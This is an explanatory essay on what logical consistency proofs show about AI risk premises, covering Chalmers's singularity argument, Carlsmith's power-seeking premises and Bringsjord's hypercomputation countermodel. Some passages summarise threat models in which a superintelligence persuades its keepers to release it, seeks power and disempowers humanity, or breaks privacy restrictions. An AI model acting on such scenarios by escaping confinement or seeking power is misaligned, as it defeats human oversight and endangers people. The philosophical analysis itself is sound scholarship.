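# What logical consistency proofs can and cannot show about AI risk premises

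## The argument for machine superintelligence and the logic needed to test it

Many arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) endangers humanity begin with the premise that people will build machines at least as intelligent as themselves, and that those machines will lead to far more intelligent ones. One way to attack such a premise is to describe a world in which it is false and prove that the description contains no contradiction. Suppose a forecaster has a credence (a degree of belief from 0 to 1) of 0.6 that human-level AI will exist by 2100. A critic describes a world in which AI never matches people, however long engineers work on it, and proves that the description is consistent, but offers no measurements or experiments. Should the forecaster's credence change?

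People who write about AI risk disagree on the answer. Much of the disagreement is about what the premise claims and what such a proof can establish.

### Good's argument and Chalmers's restatement

The statistician I. J. Good set out the basic argument in a 1965 article, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but the argument does not depend on the date.

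The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, kept the reasoning and gave it a stricter form. Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

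1. Absent defeaters, people will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, AI++ will exist before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, "soon after" means within decades, and "before too long" covers the total time for all three steps. Chalmers chose centuries to be conservative, since many advocates spoke of decades. He gave a probability only for the first step. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhere over one-half, and would have been surprised to see it within three decades of writing.

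A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Nuclear war would be one, and so would a ban or a general loss of interest. Chalmers kept the definition narrow because if everything that could prevent superintelligence counted as a defeater, the conclusion would be close to trivial. The argument assumes there are no defeaters, so a counterexample must be a world in which people want to build AI, have the means to try, and fail because they never had the capacity. A world in which AI never matches people because governments forbid the research does not qualify.

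Chalmers gives two main arguments for the first premise. One starts from the claim that the brain is a machine: people will eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and the emulation will be AI. The other starts from evolution, which produced human intelligence without any foresight, so that people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. The second premise rests on the idea that whatever method first produces AI will probably allow improvement, as learning algorithms do. (Biological reproduction is Chalmers's example of a method that produces human-level intelligence and does not obviously allow improvement.)

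The third premise is Good's argument in the form of a mathematical induction. If the first AI+ exceeds its creators by a certain ratio, and each generation can build a successor that exceeds it by at least the same ratio, then enough generations will reach any multiple of human intelligence. At 10% a generation, 49 generations give a hundredfold gain. The argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each gain were only half the one before (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), every generation would still improve on the last, but the total gain would never reach 22%.

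Chalmers acknowledges that critics could resist the argument in two ways. The brain might depend on nonphysical processes that nobody can emulate, or human intelligence might already be near an upper limit. He finds little evidence for such processes and thinks such a limit is not very plausible, but he accepts that critics may fairly raise both objections. In particular, he does not regard the question of how the brain works as "entirely settled".

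The case for risk from superintelligence needs these premises because its later steps concern machines more intelligent than their makers. Chalmers argues that a powerful AI+ or AI++ with the wrong values would bring disaster by human standards, even if those values were not hostile. If a system valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence, people would have no reason to expect to survive in the long run. Confinement would not help for long either, because a superintelligence that could communicate with its keepers would know enough psychology to talk its way out. Neither step has much force for a machine that never reaches human level. Weaker systems can still cause accidents, and people can still misuse them, but those dangers require a different argument.

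### Carlsmith's six premises and their probabilities

Later writers put a number on each step. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, is the best-known example. It divides the argument into six premises about the world by 2070 and gives each a credence on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. The premises concern "APS systems", which outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power (such as science, strategy, engineering or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. The last column below gives the running product of the credences.

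| Premise | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
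| The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, then raised the overall figure to more than 10% in May 2022 without publishing new numbers for the separate premises. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, which Carlsmith wrote in late 2025, gives a "double-digit" probability that technology from companies like the AI developer Anthropic will destroy humanity's entire future. That figure has no end date and is not broken down by premise, so it does not measure quite the same thing as the first two.

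Carlsmith is cautious about the numbers in the 2021 report. Low and high guesses for each premise gave an overall probability from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations were salient. Splitting an argument into many steps can also lower the product, because people hesitate to give any single step a very high probability. The product is also a lower bound, because the catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false.

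Still, a contradiction-free story could change Carlsmith's final estimate only by changing the credence in one of his premises. His 65% for the first premise already leaves 35% for worlds in which nobody can build APS systems by 2070, or nobody can afford to. A critic who describes such a world in detail has described part of that 35%. If the description were a reason to cut the first credence from 65% to 50%, the final product would fall from 5.1% to about 4%. Without a reason to cut any credence, the product would stay the same.

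Carlsmith's first premise also requires less than Chalmers's argument does. An APS system has to outperform the best people at some set of tasks that bring power, but it may be worse than people at everything else. APS systems might therefore exist even if AI never matches humans in every area, so a successful objection to Chalmers's argument does not necessarily work against Carlsmith's.

Other critics question the support for a premise instead of describing a world where it fails. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines the claim that agents with very different goals would all find power useful, and argues that the leading defences do not establish a version strong enough for the argument to work. This kind of objection directly affects how confident we should be in the premise.

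### Validity, models and consistency

An argument is *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are. Chalmers's argument is valid because the fourth line follows from the three premises. An argument is *sound* if it is valid and its premises are true. Logic alone cannot decide whether premises about brains and machines are true, and the real dispute is over soundness. In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011) found neither rationalist nor empiricist evidence for the doctrine of the Singularity, and classed those who hold it as fideists, people who believe on faith.

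A *theorem* is a statement that someone has proved from stated assumptions, or axioms. A *model* of a set of statements is a situation or mathematical structure in which all of them are true. A *countermodel* to a claim is a model of the assumptions in which the claim is false. One countermodel is enough to show that the claim does not follow from the assumptions.

The shrinking gains described above provide a small countermodel to the claim that if every generation of machines builds a more intelligent generation, some generation will be a hundred times as intelligent as people. With gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, each generation is more intelligent than the last, but none reaches that level. This does not refute Chalmers's argument, which requires every gain to be at least as large as the first, but it proves that the argument needs this stronger assumption. The countermodel does not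 help predict whether the returns to real AI research will shrink, hold steady or grow.

A set of statements is *consistent* if no one can derive a contradiction from it. The usual way to prove this is to describe a model, a structure in which all the statements are true. Anything that follows from the statements is also true in that structure, and no structure makes both a statement and its denial true. In the debate about AI risk, a *consistency proof* shows that the denial of some premise is consistent, usually by describing a countermodel.

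Whether a scenario counts as a countermodel depends on which assumptions it must satisfy. A world in which Napoleon won at Waterloo is consistent with the axioms of arithmetic but not with the historical record. Similarly, a scenario in which AI never matches people may be consistent with a short list of axioms about machines but not with a longer list that includes findings from neuroscience.

### The parallel postulate

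A consistency proof in geometry settled a dispute that had lasted some two thousand years. In its usual modern form, Euclid's parallel postulate is that exactly one line through a point not on a given line never meets that line. It seemed less obvious than Euclid's other axioms, and many mathematicians tried to derive it from them. Around 1830, János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky published geometries in which more than one parallel passes through the point. They found no contradiction, but they had not proved that none existed.

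Beginning with Eugenio Beltrami's work in 1868, mathematicians used models to show that the parallel postulate does not follow from Euclid's other axioms. The easiest model to picture treats the inside of a circle as the entire plane. A "point" is any point inside the circle, and a "line" is any chord without its endpoints. For any chord and any point not on it, many chords pass through that point without crossing the first one, so the parallel postulate is false in the disc. With a suitable definition of distance and angle, Euclid's other axioms are all true there. If the postulate followed from them, it would also be true in the disc. The proof is relative because it builds the disc out of ordinary Euclidean geometry, so it shows that the new geometry is consistent if Euclid's is.

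This fully answered the question, which was about which statements follow from which others, but it left open which geometry physical space has. The angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees in Euclid's geometry and to less in the geometry of the disc, so we can in principle tell the two apart by measuring. Lobachevsky looked for a difference in astronomical data and could not find one. Einstein's general theory of relativity, and observations of starlight bending near the Sun, later showed that space near massive bodies departs slightly from Euclid's geometry.

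The disc did matter to physics in one way, since anyone who was sure of Euclid because the alternatives seemed self-contradictory had lost that reason. But showing that the alternatives were *logically possible*, meaning free of contradiction, did not give them a probability. Even regularity, the principle that every possible proposition should get a credence above zero, does not determine how far above.

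### Turing machines, the halting problem and hypercomputation

The best-known countermodel to the first premise of Chalmers's argument depends on a limit to what computers can do. A *Turing machine*, which Alan Turing described in 1936, is the standard mathematical model of a step-by-step procedure. It has an unlimited tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. At each step, the table determines what the head writes, which way it moves and which rule applies next. Given enough time, a Turing machine can compute anything an ordinary computer can, including anything an AI system running on ordinary computers can compute.

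No Turing machine can solve the *halting problem*, which is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will finish or run for ever. Suppose a program H could do this. One could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would finish when run on its own text. If H's answer is "finishes", D goes into an endless loop; if the answer is "runs for ever", D stops. When D is run on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about D, and no program can do what H was supposed to do. This result rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but people and computers can still settle particular cases, and often do.

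*Hypercomputation* is computing something that no Turing machine can compute, such as the full solution to the halting problem. Turing studied machines with an "oracle", a component that supplies the answers to such a problem. Mathematicians reason about these machines without contradiction, though nobody has built one. The halting theorem limits Turing machines but doesn't establish which physical objects are Turing machines. One can therefore suppose, without contradicting the theorem, that humans hypercompute while AI, and the process of building it, stay within what Turing machines can do. The supposition must include the building process because, as Chalmers points out, AI need not be an ordinary computer, so if brains used some noncomputable process, engineers might be able to put the same process into a machine.

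## The view that belief is unreasonable if the premise could consistently fail

The countermodel in which people hypercompute comes from critics who think that belief in machine superintelligence is unreasonable. Bringsjord and Bringsjord stated that conclusion in their abstract, which does not mention a consistency proof. The proof appears in the full chapter of the same title, published in 2012 with Paul Bello of the US Office of Naval Research as a third author. The three argue that nobody has good enough grounds to believe that the Singularity will occur. They write that their conclusion "in no way implies that S is false", where S is the claim that the Singularity will occur.

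They use "the Singularity" to mean only the arrival, in less than a century, of computing machines vastly more intelligent than people. They consider a century generous, since Good had expected such machines by 2000 and later advocates had named dates such as 2021 and 2030. They thought Chalmers's "within centuries" was too long to count as the foreseeable future.

They treat Chalmers's argument as the main case for belief and shorten it to three premises: human intelligence will create AI (P1); if there is AI, it will create AI+ (P2); and if there is AI+, it will create AI++ (P3). The conclusion is that there will be AI++. They accept that the argument is valid and attack the premises.

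The shorter version omits Chalmers's phrase "absent defeaters", which makes P1 easier to attack, since a nuclear war that ended all research would make it false. The chosen countermodel also works against Chalmers's own wording, because it needs no defeaters.

### Weighty, unseen and temporally removed events

On their account, the Singularity is a weighty, unseen and temporally removed ("wutr") event. An event is weighty if rational people would change their beliefs and behaviour a good deal on learning of it, and unseen if it involves beings that are still invisible. It is temporally removed if it lies beyond the recent past or the immediate future, as do the First World War and a future earthquake that drops much of California into the Pacific. The standard examples of wutr events are the miracles of the Christian creeds, such as the Resurrection and the virgin birth. They claim only that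 belief in the Singularity has the same structure as belief in these miracles and has to meet the same standards, not that the Singularity is supernatural.

The class also includes some ordinary forecasts. Suppose an epidemiologist predicts that a new strain of influenza will kill millions of people within the next fifty years. That event is weighty and far off, and it involves a virus nobody has seen. The epidemiologist relies on the record of earlier pandemics, so a fair standard for this class must allow that kind of evidence.

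A proposition belongs to the class only if it entails that some being exists or some event occurs, so denials of such events fall outside it. Under this framework, a person who is sure that AI will never match people therefore does not have to prove anything, even though that belief is also a forecast about the same machines.

### Chisholm's ladder and the three standards

The scale for measuring how strong someone's grounds are comes from the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm. It has nine levels, from "certainly false" to "certain", with "counterbalanced" in the middle. The table lists the levels in the upper half and, for each one, the form of rationalism that requires premises to be at that level or higher.

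| Level | Example | Form of rationalism |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 1 = 1; "I exist" | Strong |
| Evident | There is a cup in front of me, and I can see it | Moderate |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Guilt, as a US murder conviction requires it | |
| Probable | Anything a rational person would sooner bet on than against | Weak |
| Counterbalanced | Anything a rational person would not bet on either way | |

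The levels are not numbers, but "probable" begins just above an even chance. The forecaster whose credence in human-level AI by 2100 is 0.6 holds that claim only as probable. Carlsmith's 65% for his first premise is at about that level.

They then define three views about what belief in a wutr proposition requires:

- *Rationalism* requires a deductive argument whose steps are all valid and whose premises are all at least probable.
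- *Empiricism* requires direct sense perception of the being or event itself, by someone whose brain works normally. A deductive argument may add to what that person perceives.
- *Fideism* is the view that one ought to believe the proposition despite having little or no evidence, so that every argument for it has at least one premise that is counterbalanced or worse.

Fideists also range from the most timid, who rely on a premise that is merely counterbalanced, to the bravest, who believe outright contradictions. The chapter's example of a brave fideist is the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard.

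Their own view is strong rationalism, which holds that nobody should believe a wutr proposition without an outright proof from premises that are each certain. If a consistency proof shows that P1 can be false without contradicting logic or mathematics, then nobody can prove P1 from logic and mathematics. For a strong rationalist, that is almost enough to make belief in P1 unreasonable, whatever engineers have achieved.

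Under this standard, a strong rationalist could not believe any forecast about influenza, earthquakes or machines, because nobody can derive one from truths like 1 = 1 and "I exist". The paper's example of something a strong rationalist may believe is "1 = 1 or Q", which is true whatever Q is.

The charge of fideism also rests on an argument by elimination, which holds that belief in the Singularity must be rationalist, empiricist or fideist, and that it is neither of the first two. Excluding rationalism altogether requires showing that at least one premise is not even probable, because weak rationalism requires only that the premises be probable.

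Weak rationalism is too lenient. Under the "weakest-link principle", an argument is as strong as its weakest part. But if P1 has a probability of 0.6, and P2 and P3 each have the same probability given the premises before them, the probability that all three are true is only about 0.22. Their probabilities would have to average about 0.8 to make the conclusion more likely than not. A believer could therefore satisfy weak rationalism and still be wrong to bet on superintelligence.

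### The three suppositions and the proof

They derive the denial of P1 from three assumptions: people are information-processing machines more powerful than Turing machines, such as infinite-time Turing machines; AI runs on ordinary Turing-level processing; and the process of creating AI is Turing-computable, meaning that a Turing machine could carry it out. They write that one can easily prove from these that AI never reaches the human level, but they leave the proof to the reader.

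An infinite-time Turing machine has the same tape, head and finite list of rules as an ordinary Turing machine, but it can complete infinitely many steps and then carry on. One can picture the first step taking half a second, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on, so that all of them are over after one second. Hamkins and Lewis (2008), in *Infinite Time Turing Machines*, worked out the theory of these machines from a definition that Jeffrey Kidder gave in 1989.

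Hamkins and Lewis had to specify the state of the machine at that moment. The head returns to the first square and the machine enters a special "limit state". Each square keeps the symbol it settled on, 0 or 1. A square that never settled gets a 1. The machine then follows its rules again, one step at a time, until it stops or reaches another limit.

Such a machine can solve the halting problem. It simulates an ordinary program on a given input. If the program finishes, the machine writes "finishes" and stops. Otherwise, the machine enters the limit state after simulating infinitely many steps, writes "runs for ever" and stops.

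The same method works on questions in arithmetic. To determine whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, the machine can test 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop if it finds an exception. If it reaches the limit state, there are no exceptions. Hamkins and Lewis prove that infinite-time machines can decide the truth of every statement of arithmetic.

The rest of the proof is short:

1. People can do whatever an infinite-time Turing machine can do, so they can solve the halting problem.
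2. Every AI system is a Turing machine, and no Turing machine solves the halting problem. For each AI system there is therefore some program and input for which the system gives a wrong answer or none.
3. There must be infinitely many such cases. If there were only finitely many, one could add a table of the right answers to the system, and the result would be a Turing machine that solves the halting problem.
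4. So every AI system fails on infinitely many questions that people can answer. If reaching the human level means being able to compute whatever people can compute, no AI system ever reaches it.

Without the supposition that the building process is Turing-computable, people who hypercompute could work out the answers themselves and store them in their machines. The hundredth machine could be right about the first hundred questions on some list, the thousandth about the first thousand, and so on. Each machine would be an ordinary computer, but the series as a whole would cover every question. This cannot happen if the building process is Turing-computable, because a single Turing machine could then answer any question on the list by building and running the machine with the same number, and so solve the halting problem.

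AI in this world can still improve without end. Suppose the nth machine in a series runs a program for n steps and answers "runs for ever" if the program has not finished by then. For any given program, every machine from some point in the series onwards gives the right answer, although no machine is right about every program.

The proof also does not limit how well an AI system can do on a finite set of tests, since for any such set some Turing machine has the answers built in. An AI system could get full marks on every exam that people ever set and still fall short in the sense of step 4.

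The people in the model also have limits. *Infinite Time Turing Machines: Supertask Computation* explains that infinite-time machines cannot solve their own halting problem, by the same argument that rules out a halting program for ordinary machines.

The suppositions are consistent for much the same reason that the geometry of the disc is. We can interpret "people" as infinite-time machines, "AI systems" as ordinary Turing machines, and "building" as a computable function whose outputs are the AI systems' programs. These are all objects in standard set theory, so the suppositions can lead to a contradiction only if set theory does. This does not show that real people could be such machines. Hamkins and Lewis say they are more interested in what is mathematically possible to compute than in what is physically possible.

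Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello conclude that P1 is not certain because its denial is consistent. This inference needs one more step, since a proposition can be certain even if its denial contradicts no axiom of mathematics. "I exist" is such a proposition on Chisholm's scale. The step is easy to supply, because nobody knows by introspection that people will build AI. But neither Good nor Chalmers had called P1 certain, and each had only thought it more likely than not.

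### Reasonable doubt about the human mind

They argue that the same reasoning also shows that none of the three premises is evident or beyond reasonable doubt. Their reason is that some people believe the human mind processes information in ways no Turing machine can, and it is not beyond reasonable doubt that this view is false. In support, they cite earlier work by Selmer Bringsjord, including *Superminds* (2003), written with Michael Zenzen.

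The consistency proof does not show that belief in P1 is unreasonable. Whether doubt about P1 is reasonable depends on how brains work, and the proof gives no information about that. The comparison with a murder trial is helpful. A defence lawyer can always tell a consistent story in which the defendant's unknown twin did it, but jurors need some sign that the twin exists before they acquit. Similarly, the story about hypercomputing people gives reasonable doubt about P1 only if there is some reason to think that people hypercompute.

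So this part of the chapter depends on Bringsjord's positive arguments for hypercomputing minds. If those arguments raise a reasonable doubt about the premise, then the premise is neither evident nor certain, and the consistency proof is unnecessary. If they do not, the proof cannot raise that doubt either.

The model that makes P1 false also makes P2 and P3 true. Human-level AI never exists in the model, so the first half of P2, "If there is AI, there will be AI+", is false, and standard formal logic counts any conditional with a false first half as true. The same goes for P3. Attacking P2 or P3 therefore requires a different argument.

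### The evidence as it stood in 2012

Their remaining objections to P1 are empirical. They argue that if P1 were evident, people should be able to perceive something that supports it, and that there is no such thing. A sharp toddler, they write, "makes a mockery of any computing machine" that tries to communicate in natural language. They also point to automatic programming, one of the original ambitions of AI. In 2012, they write, no machine could take a standard mathematical description of a function on the natural numbers and produce a program to compute it, even for functions assigned in introductory classes.

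Read literally, the programming test is too hard for any Turing machine, because it requires a machine that can handle an arbitrary function. For any program, there is a function whose value is always 1 if that program runs forever and always 0 if it finishes. A program that computes this function only has to print 1 every time or 0 every time, but a machine that always chose correctly between the two would solve the halting problem. By contrast, the part about beginners' exercises was an observation about the software of the day, which later software could and did overturn.

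The case against calling P1 even probable uses the same observations and adds some history. Its proponents trace AI back to Aristotle's work on reasoning, more than two thousand years ago. Hardware now moves information far faster than the brain does, yet machines could not solve programming problems as well as a mediocre novice. The proponents therefore find it "highly unlikely" that people will produce AI.

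They rightly concede that this "isn't much of an argument". Electronic computers did not exist for most of those two thousand years, so the record is a poor guide to what engineers with computers can do in a century. Still, this is the only part of the case against P1 that would give the forecaster at 0.6 a direct reason to lower that estimate. The consistency proof concerns certainty, which the forecaster never claimed, and a claim open to reasonable doubt can still be probable.

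Bringsjord had also conceded in 1992 that machines would one day pass the Turing test, though he didn't say when. In this test, a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by conversation alone.

### The demand for an account of AI+

Their more philosophical objection to weak rationalism is about what AI+ is supposed to be. They argue that anyone who accepts the three premises as probable claims to know that machines with a higher level of intelligence than ours will probably arrive, and that someone who knows this must also know what the difference in intelligence consists in. They searched the writings of people who expect the Singularity and found no account of that difference.

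They agree with Chalmers that what a machine computes is more important than how fast it computes it, so greater speed would not satisfy them. They want the difference between people and AI+ stated in terms of the functions each can compute.

They consider the reply that AI+ might play better chess than any person, solve larger logical puzzles or score higher on intelligence tests. They answer that if aliens landed and announced that they could play perfect chess, nobody should be very impressed, because an algorithm for perfect chess has long been known and the aliens would only have hardware fast enough to run it. They also expected that computers would soon be able to coordinate every vehicle on the planet in real time, and would not call those computers ultraintelligent either.

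No ordinary computer could ever meet this demand. A person with pencil, paper and unlimited time can carry out the steps of any Turing machine, and so can compute any function that an ordinary computer can. By the same measure, a beginner at chess is the equal of the world champion, because the beginner could work through a perfect chess program by hand. The measure does not capture the champion's advantage over the beginner, or what most people mean by intelligence.

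It is also doubtful that knowing there is a difference requires knowing what it consists in. A clinical trial can give doctors good reason to think that one drug works better than another years before anyone can explain why. Similarly, someone can have evidence that AI+ is coming without having an account of what it is, though such an account would make predictions about it clearer and easier to test.

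A footnote to this argument matters for AI risk. It suggests that people who expect the Singularity tend to confuse intelligence with power, especially the power that comes from speed and access to information. These people imagine machines connected to all the digital information on the planet suddenly breaking through every privacy restriction and exploiting what they find. The footnote calls this idea coherent and allows that it may even be likely to come true. It denies only that such machines would have any fundamentally new functionality.

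Carlsmith's first premise does not require new functionality in that sense, since speed and information alone could make a system better than the best people at tasks that bring power. So someone could accept everything in the chapter about the Singularity and still worry about the machines mentioned in its footnote.

### The companion paper

In the same year, Selmer Bringsjord published a second attack on Chalmers's argument, *Belief in The Singularity is Logically Brittle*, in a *Journal of Consciousness Studies* symposium on Chalmers's article. The publication list of his research group at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute gives him as the only author (RAIR Lab, 2022). Chalmers replied to all 26 contributions. He counted seven contributors as wholehearted sceptics and said that three of them, including Bringsjord, engaged with his arguments in detail.

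According to Chalmers's summary, the paper's main argument is that systems at the Turing level can never create systems above it. A series of ordinary computers that design other ordinary computers would therefore never reach AI++, so one of the premises must be false. The secondary argument is that people are above the Turing level and AI is restricted to it, so AI can never match them.

The secondary argument claims that people actually hypercompute. In the chapter, Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello needed only to suppose this, because they aimed to show that P1 could be false. To show that a premise *is* false, Bringsjord needs evidence that people do hypercompute.

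The main argument would apply even if every human being were a Turing machine, so it can be used against the later premises, which the chapter's model cannot. But it relies on the assumption that AI++ must be above the Turing level. This assumption again measures intelligence by the functions a system can compute, a measure Chalmers rejects in his reply. Vernor Vinge and Michael Anissimov raised other objections to the chapter in short replies in the same book.

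Bringsjord's own position is stronger than the chapter's. According to a biographical note in Aarhus University's *Abstract Christioph Bartneck*, he claims to have deduced by reasoning alone that the human mind will always be superior to computing machines.

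## The view that the consistency proof removes only certainty

One answer to Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello is to accept their proof but deny that it matters. On this view, the proof shows only that nobody can be certain of P1, the premise that people will create AI, and hardly anyone was. A forecaster who gives P1 a probability of 0.6 already accepts that a world without human-level AI is logically possible. The proof gives the forecaster no reason to think such a world more likely, and so no reason to lower that figure.

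This answer is stronger because the support for P1 was never certain. In a 2012 reply to his critics, Chalmers relied mainly on brain emulation. He thought it more than likely that by the end of this century people would be able to simulate individual brain cells and their connections very well. He allowed another century for whatever else in the brain matters to intelligent behaviour, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates" and said they were not science.

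The premises could still lose support, as one of Chalmers's other arguments did in the same reply. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had questioned his inference from evolution. Anyone who asks how hard it is for intelligence to evolve must live on a planet where it did, even if that happened on only one planet in a trillion, so its evolution here is weak evidence that engineers can repeat it. Octopuses, whose intelligence evolved separately from ours, are better evidence. Because of this worry and another about the complexity of evolution, Chalmers moved the evolutionary argument to a secondary role.

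### Tomorrow's sunrise

The proof that P1 could be false uses infinite-time Turing machines, but a much shorter proof would have been enough. The axioms of set theory contain no terms for people, computers or the Sun. Given any structure in which all the axioms are true, we can add the sentence "The Sun will rise tomorrow" and count it as false. Every axiom is still true, because none of them involves the new sentence. So if set theory is consistent, it is also consistent with the Sun not rising tomorrow.

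The same proof works for "People will create AI", "Smoking causes lung cancer" and every other empirical claim. It also works if one counts the new sentence as true instead of false, so "People will never create AI" does not follow from set theory either. By the same standard, nobody can be certain of that claim, and the proof does not help a forecaster choose between the two.

Unlike the shorter proof, the longer one shows that mathematics alone does not guarantee P1. One might argue that brains compute and a Turing machine can carry out any computation, so some machine must be able to do whatever a brain does. The model with hypercomputing people shows that this argument also needs the claim that brains compute nothing a Turing machine cannot. Anyone who had overlooked that claim learns from the proof that the argument depends on it, but not whether it is true.

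A proposition can also be certain without being a theorem of set theory. "I exist" is an example. This matters little for whether P1 is certain, but it matters more for whether P1 is evident, a lower level on Chisholm's scale, because Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello use the same reasoning to deny that it is. They count it as evident that there is a cup in plain view, while accepting that the person looking at it might be hallucinating, so it is consistent to deny that the cup is there. If a consistent denial doesn't stop the cup's presence from being evident, it can't stop P1 from being evident either. Only a difference in the evidence can do that, and there is one, because people can see cups but not the future.

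### Chalmers's four objections

Chalmers was answering Bringsjord's journal paper, which asserts that people hypercompute. The chapter only supposes it, so an objection that succeeds against the paper may leave the chapter's model untouched. One of Chalmers's four objections is that there is little reason to believe that people hypercompute. Bringsjord gave no argument for it in the paper, and Chalmers thinks that Bringsjord's arguments elsewhere, which start from Gödel's incompleteness theorems, fail. This is a fair objection to the paper, but it plainly doesn't affect the chapter's model, because a countermodel does not have to be likely.

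Even if people do hypercompute, Chalmers sees no obvious reason why engineers could not build the natural process responsible into a machine, and Bringsjord gives no argument that they could not. The chapter's model stays consistent because it supposes that they cannot, but the objection shows that the model is odd, because people in it have a physical process in their heads that they can never use anywhere else, however long they study it.

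Another objection is to the paper's claim that a Turing-level system can never create anything above its own level. According to Chalmers, computability theory rules this out only for a system limited to its own internal resources and digital inputs and outputs. A system that could observe and handle noncomputational processes in the world might follow an ordinary program to assemble a machine that does what no program can. Random numbers are a modest example. If radioactive decay is truly random, no program can reliably print the sequence of clicks a Geiger counter will make, but a program could direct a robot to build the counter. The chapter again avoids the objection by supposition, since every AI system in its model runs on Turing-level processing.

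Only the remaining objection concerns the bare possibility. Chalmers argues that how intelligent a system is does not depend on its computational class. If people are at the Turing level, then so are mice, apes and Einstein, and Bringsjord gives no reason to think that any human being is near the top of that level. This leaves plenty of room for AI+ and AI++ within it.

The same point exposes a gap in the chapter's proof. P1 concerns intelligence in a fairly ordinary sense, and a machine that fails on infinitely many halting questions could still match people at science, conversation and planning. So the model is not a countermodel to P1 as it stands. Bringsjord could repair it by also supposing that science, conversation and planning all depend on hypercomputation. The result would still be consistent, but it would make a much stronger claim about the human mind.

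Chalmers does, however, defend logical possibility in the same reply, against the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thinks that mere logical possibilities do not deserve to be taken seriously. They disagree about zombies, imaginary beings that are physically identical to people but have no consciousness. Chalmers holds that if zombies are even logically possible, there is a gap between the physical facts and the facts about consciousness. Like the dispute over the parallel postulate, this one is about what follows from what, so a single consistent case is enough, as it would not be for a forecast about engineering.

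### The replies of Vinge and Anissimov

Eden, Moor and colleagues printed two short replies after the chapter in their 2012 collection, *Singularity Hypotheses*. In one, Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist and novelist who popularized the word "singularity" in this sense, objected to the standard of proof. He wrote that pure rationalism is "not much use outside of mathematics" and that scientists do better to combine reasoning with observations and experiments designed to disprove as much as possible, as quickly as possible.

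Vinge admitted that people can rarely do this for future technology, since they cannot experiment on machines that do not exist. He recommended that, like planners, they instead write down several scenarios, work out which risks, symptoms and benchmarks would show that one was coming true, and watch for those signs. They would not have to prove that any scenario will happen. The model with hypercomputing people could be one scenario, but it would need its own symptoms, such as a task that people do reliably and machines keep failing at for no other apparent reason.

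He was also relaxed about the charge of fideism. He thought that if entrepreneurs had no faith of this kind, there would be fewer failures, but the world would lose or postpone many wonderful innovations. This is a good defence of people who start companies, because they need to act before the evidence is in. But the chapter is about belief, and the defence is less useful to someone who only wants to know whether P1 is true.

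Vinge answered the demand for an account of AI+. He proposed taking a machine that passes the Turing test and running it much faster, which he called "weak superhumanity". He expected much more from superintelligence, but he thought this goal was at least as specific as Turing's test. He also thought the computers and software of 2012 could probably already do about as well as people on the chapter's own benchmark, automatic programming for simple functions.

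The futurist writer Michael Anissimov wrote the other reply. He took the hypercomputing-humans model to be the substance of the chapter, and found it hard to see what basis Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello had for claiming that people are more powerful than Turing machines. They only suppose this in the passage he quoted, but his question is the right one to ask about their next step, the claim that P1 is open to reasonable doubt.

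Anissimov's own case for P1 combines the Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can compute anything a step-by-step procedure can, with the assumption that intelligence is a collection of fuzzy algorithms. Together they imply that a Turing machine can be intelligent. The argument depends almost entirely on the assumption about algorithms, which Bringsjord denies. Anissimov says that cognitive scientists accept it almost universally, and if so, that is some evidence for it. He adds that people have often been wrong to think themselves exceptional, as when they believed they were separate from the animal kingdom. That record gives some reason to doubt that only people hypercompute, but it cannot establish how neurons work.

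### Logical and epistemic possibility

Much of the confusion comes from the word "possible". A supposition can be logically consistent and still conflict with physics or with a well-known fact. The table gives an example of each case.

| Supposition | Consistent with logic and set theory? | Consistent with known physics? | Consistent with what people know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a largest prime number | No | No | No |
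| A machine does useful work for ever without a source of energy | Yes | No | No |
| Napoleon won at Waterloo | Yes | Yes | No |
| It will rain in Paris on 1 June 2050 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The consistency proof shows that the hypercomputing-humans model is logically possible, which places it above the largest prime number. It does not show which of the other rows the model belongs with. In *Supermachines and Superminds*, the philosopher Eric Steinhart accepts that a hierarchy of ever more complex machines is logically possible. But he thinks all known organisms, including humans, are likely to be finite state machines, which have limited memory and are weaker than Turing machines.

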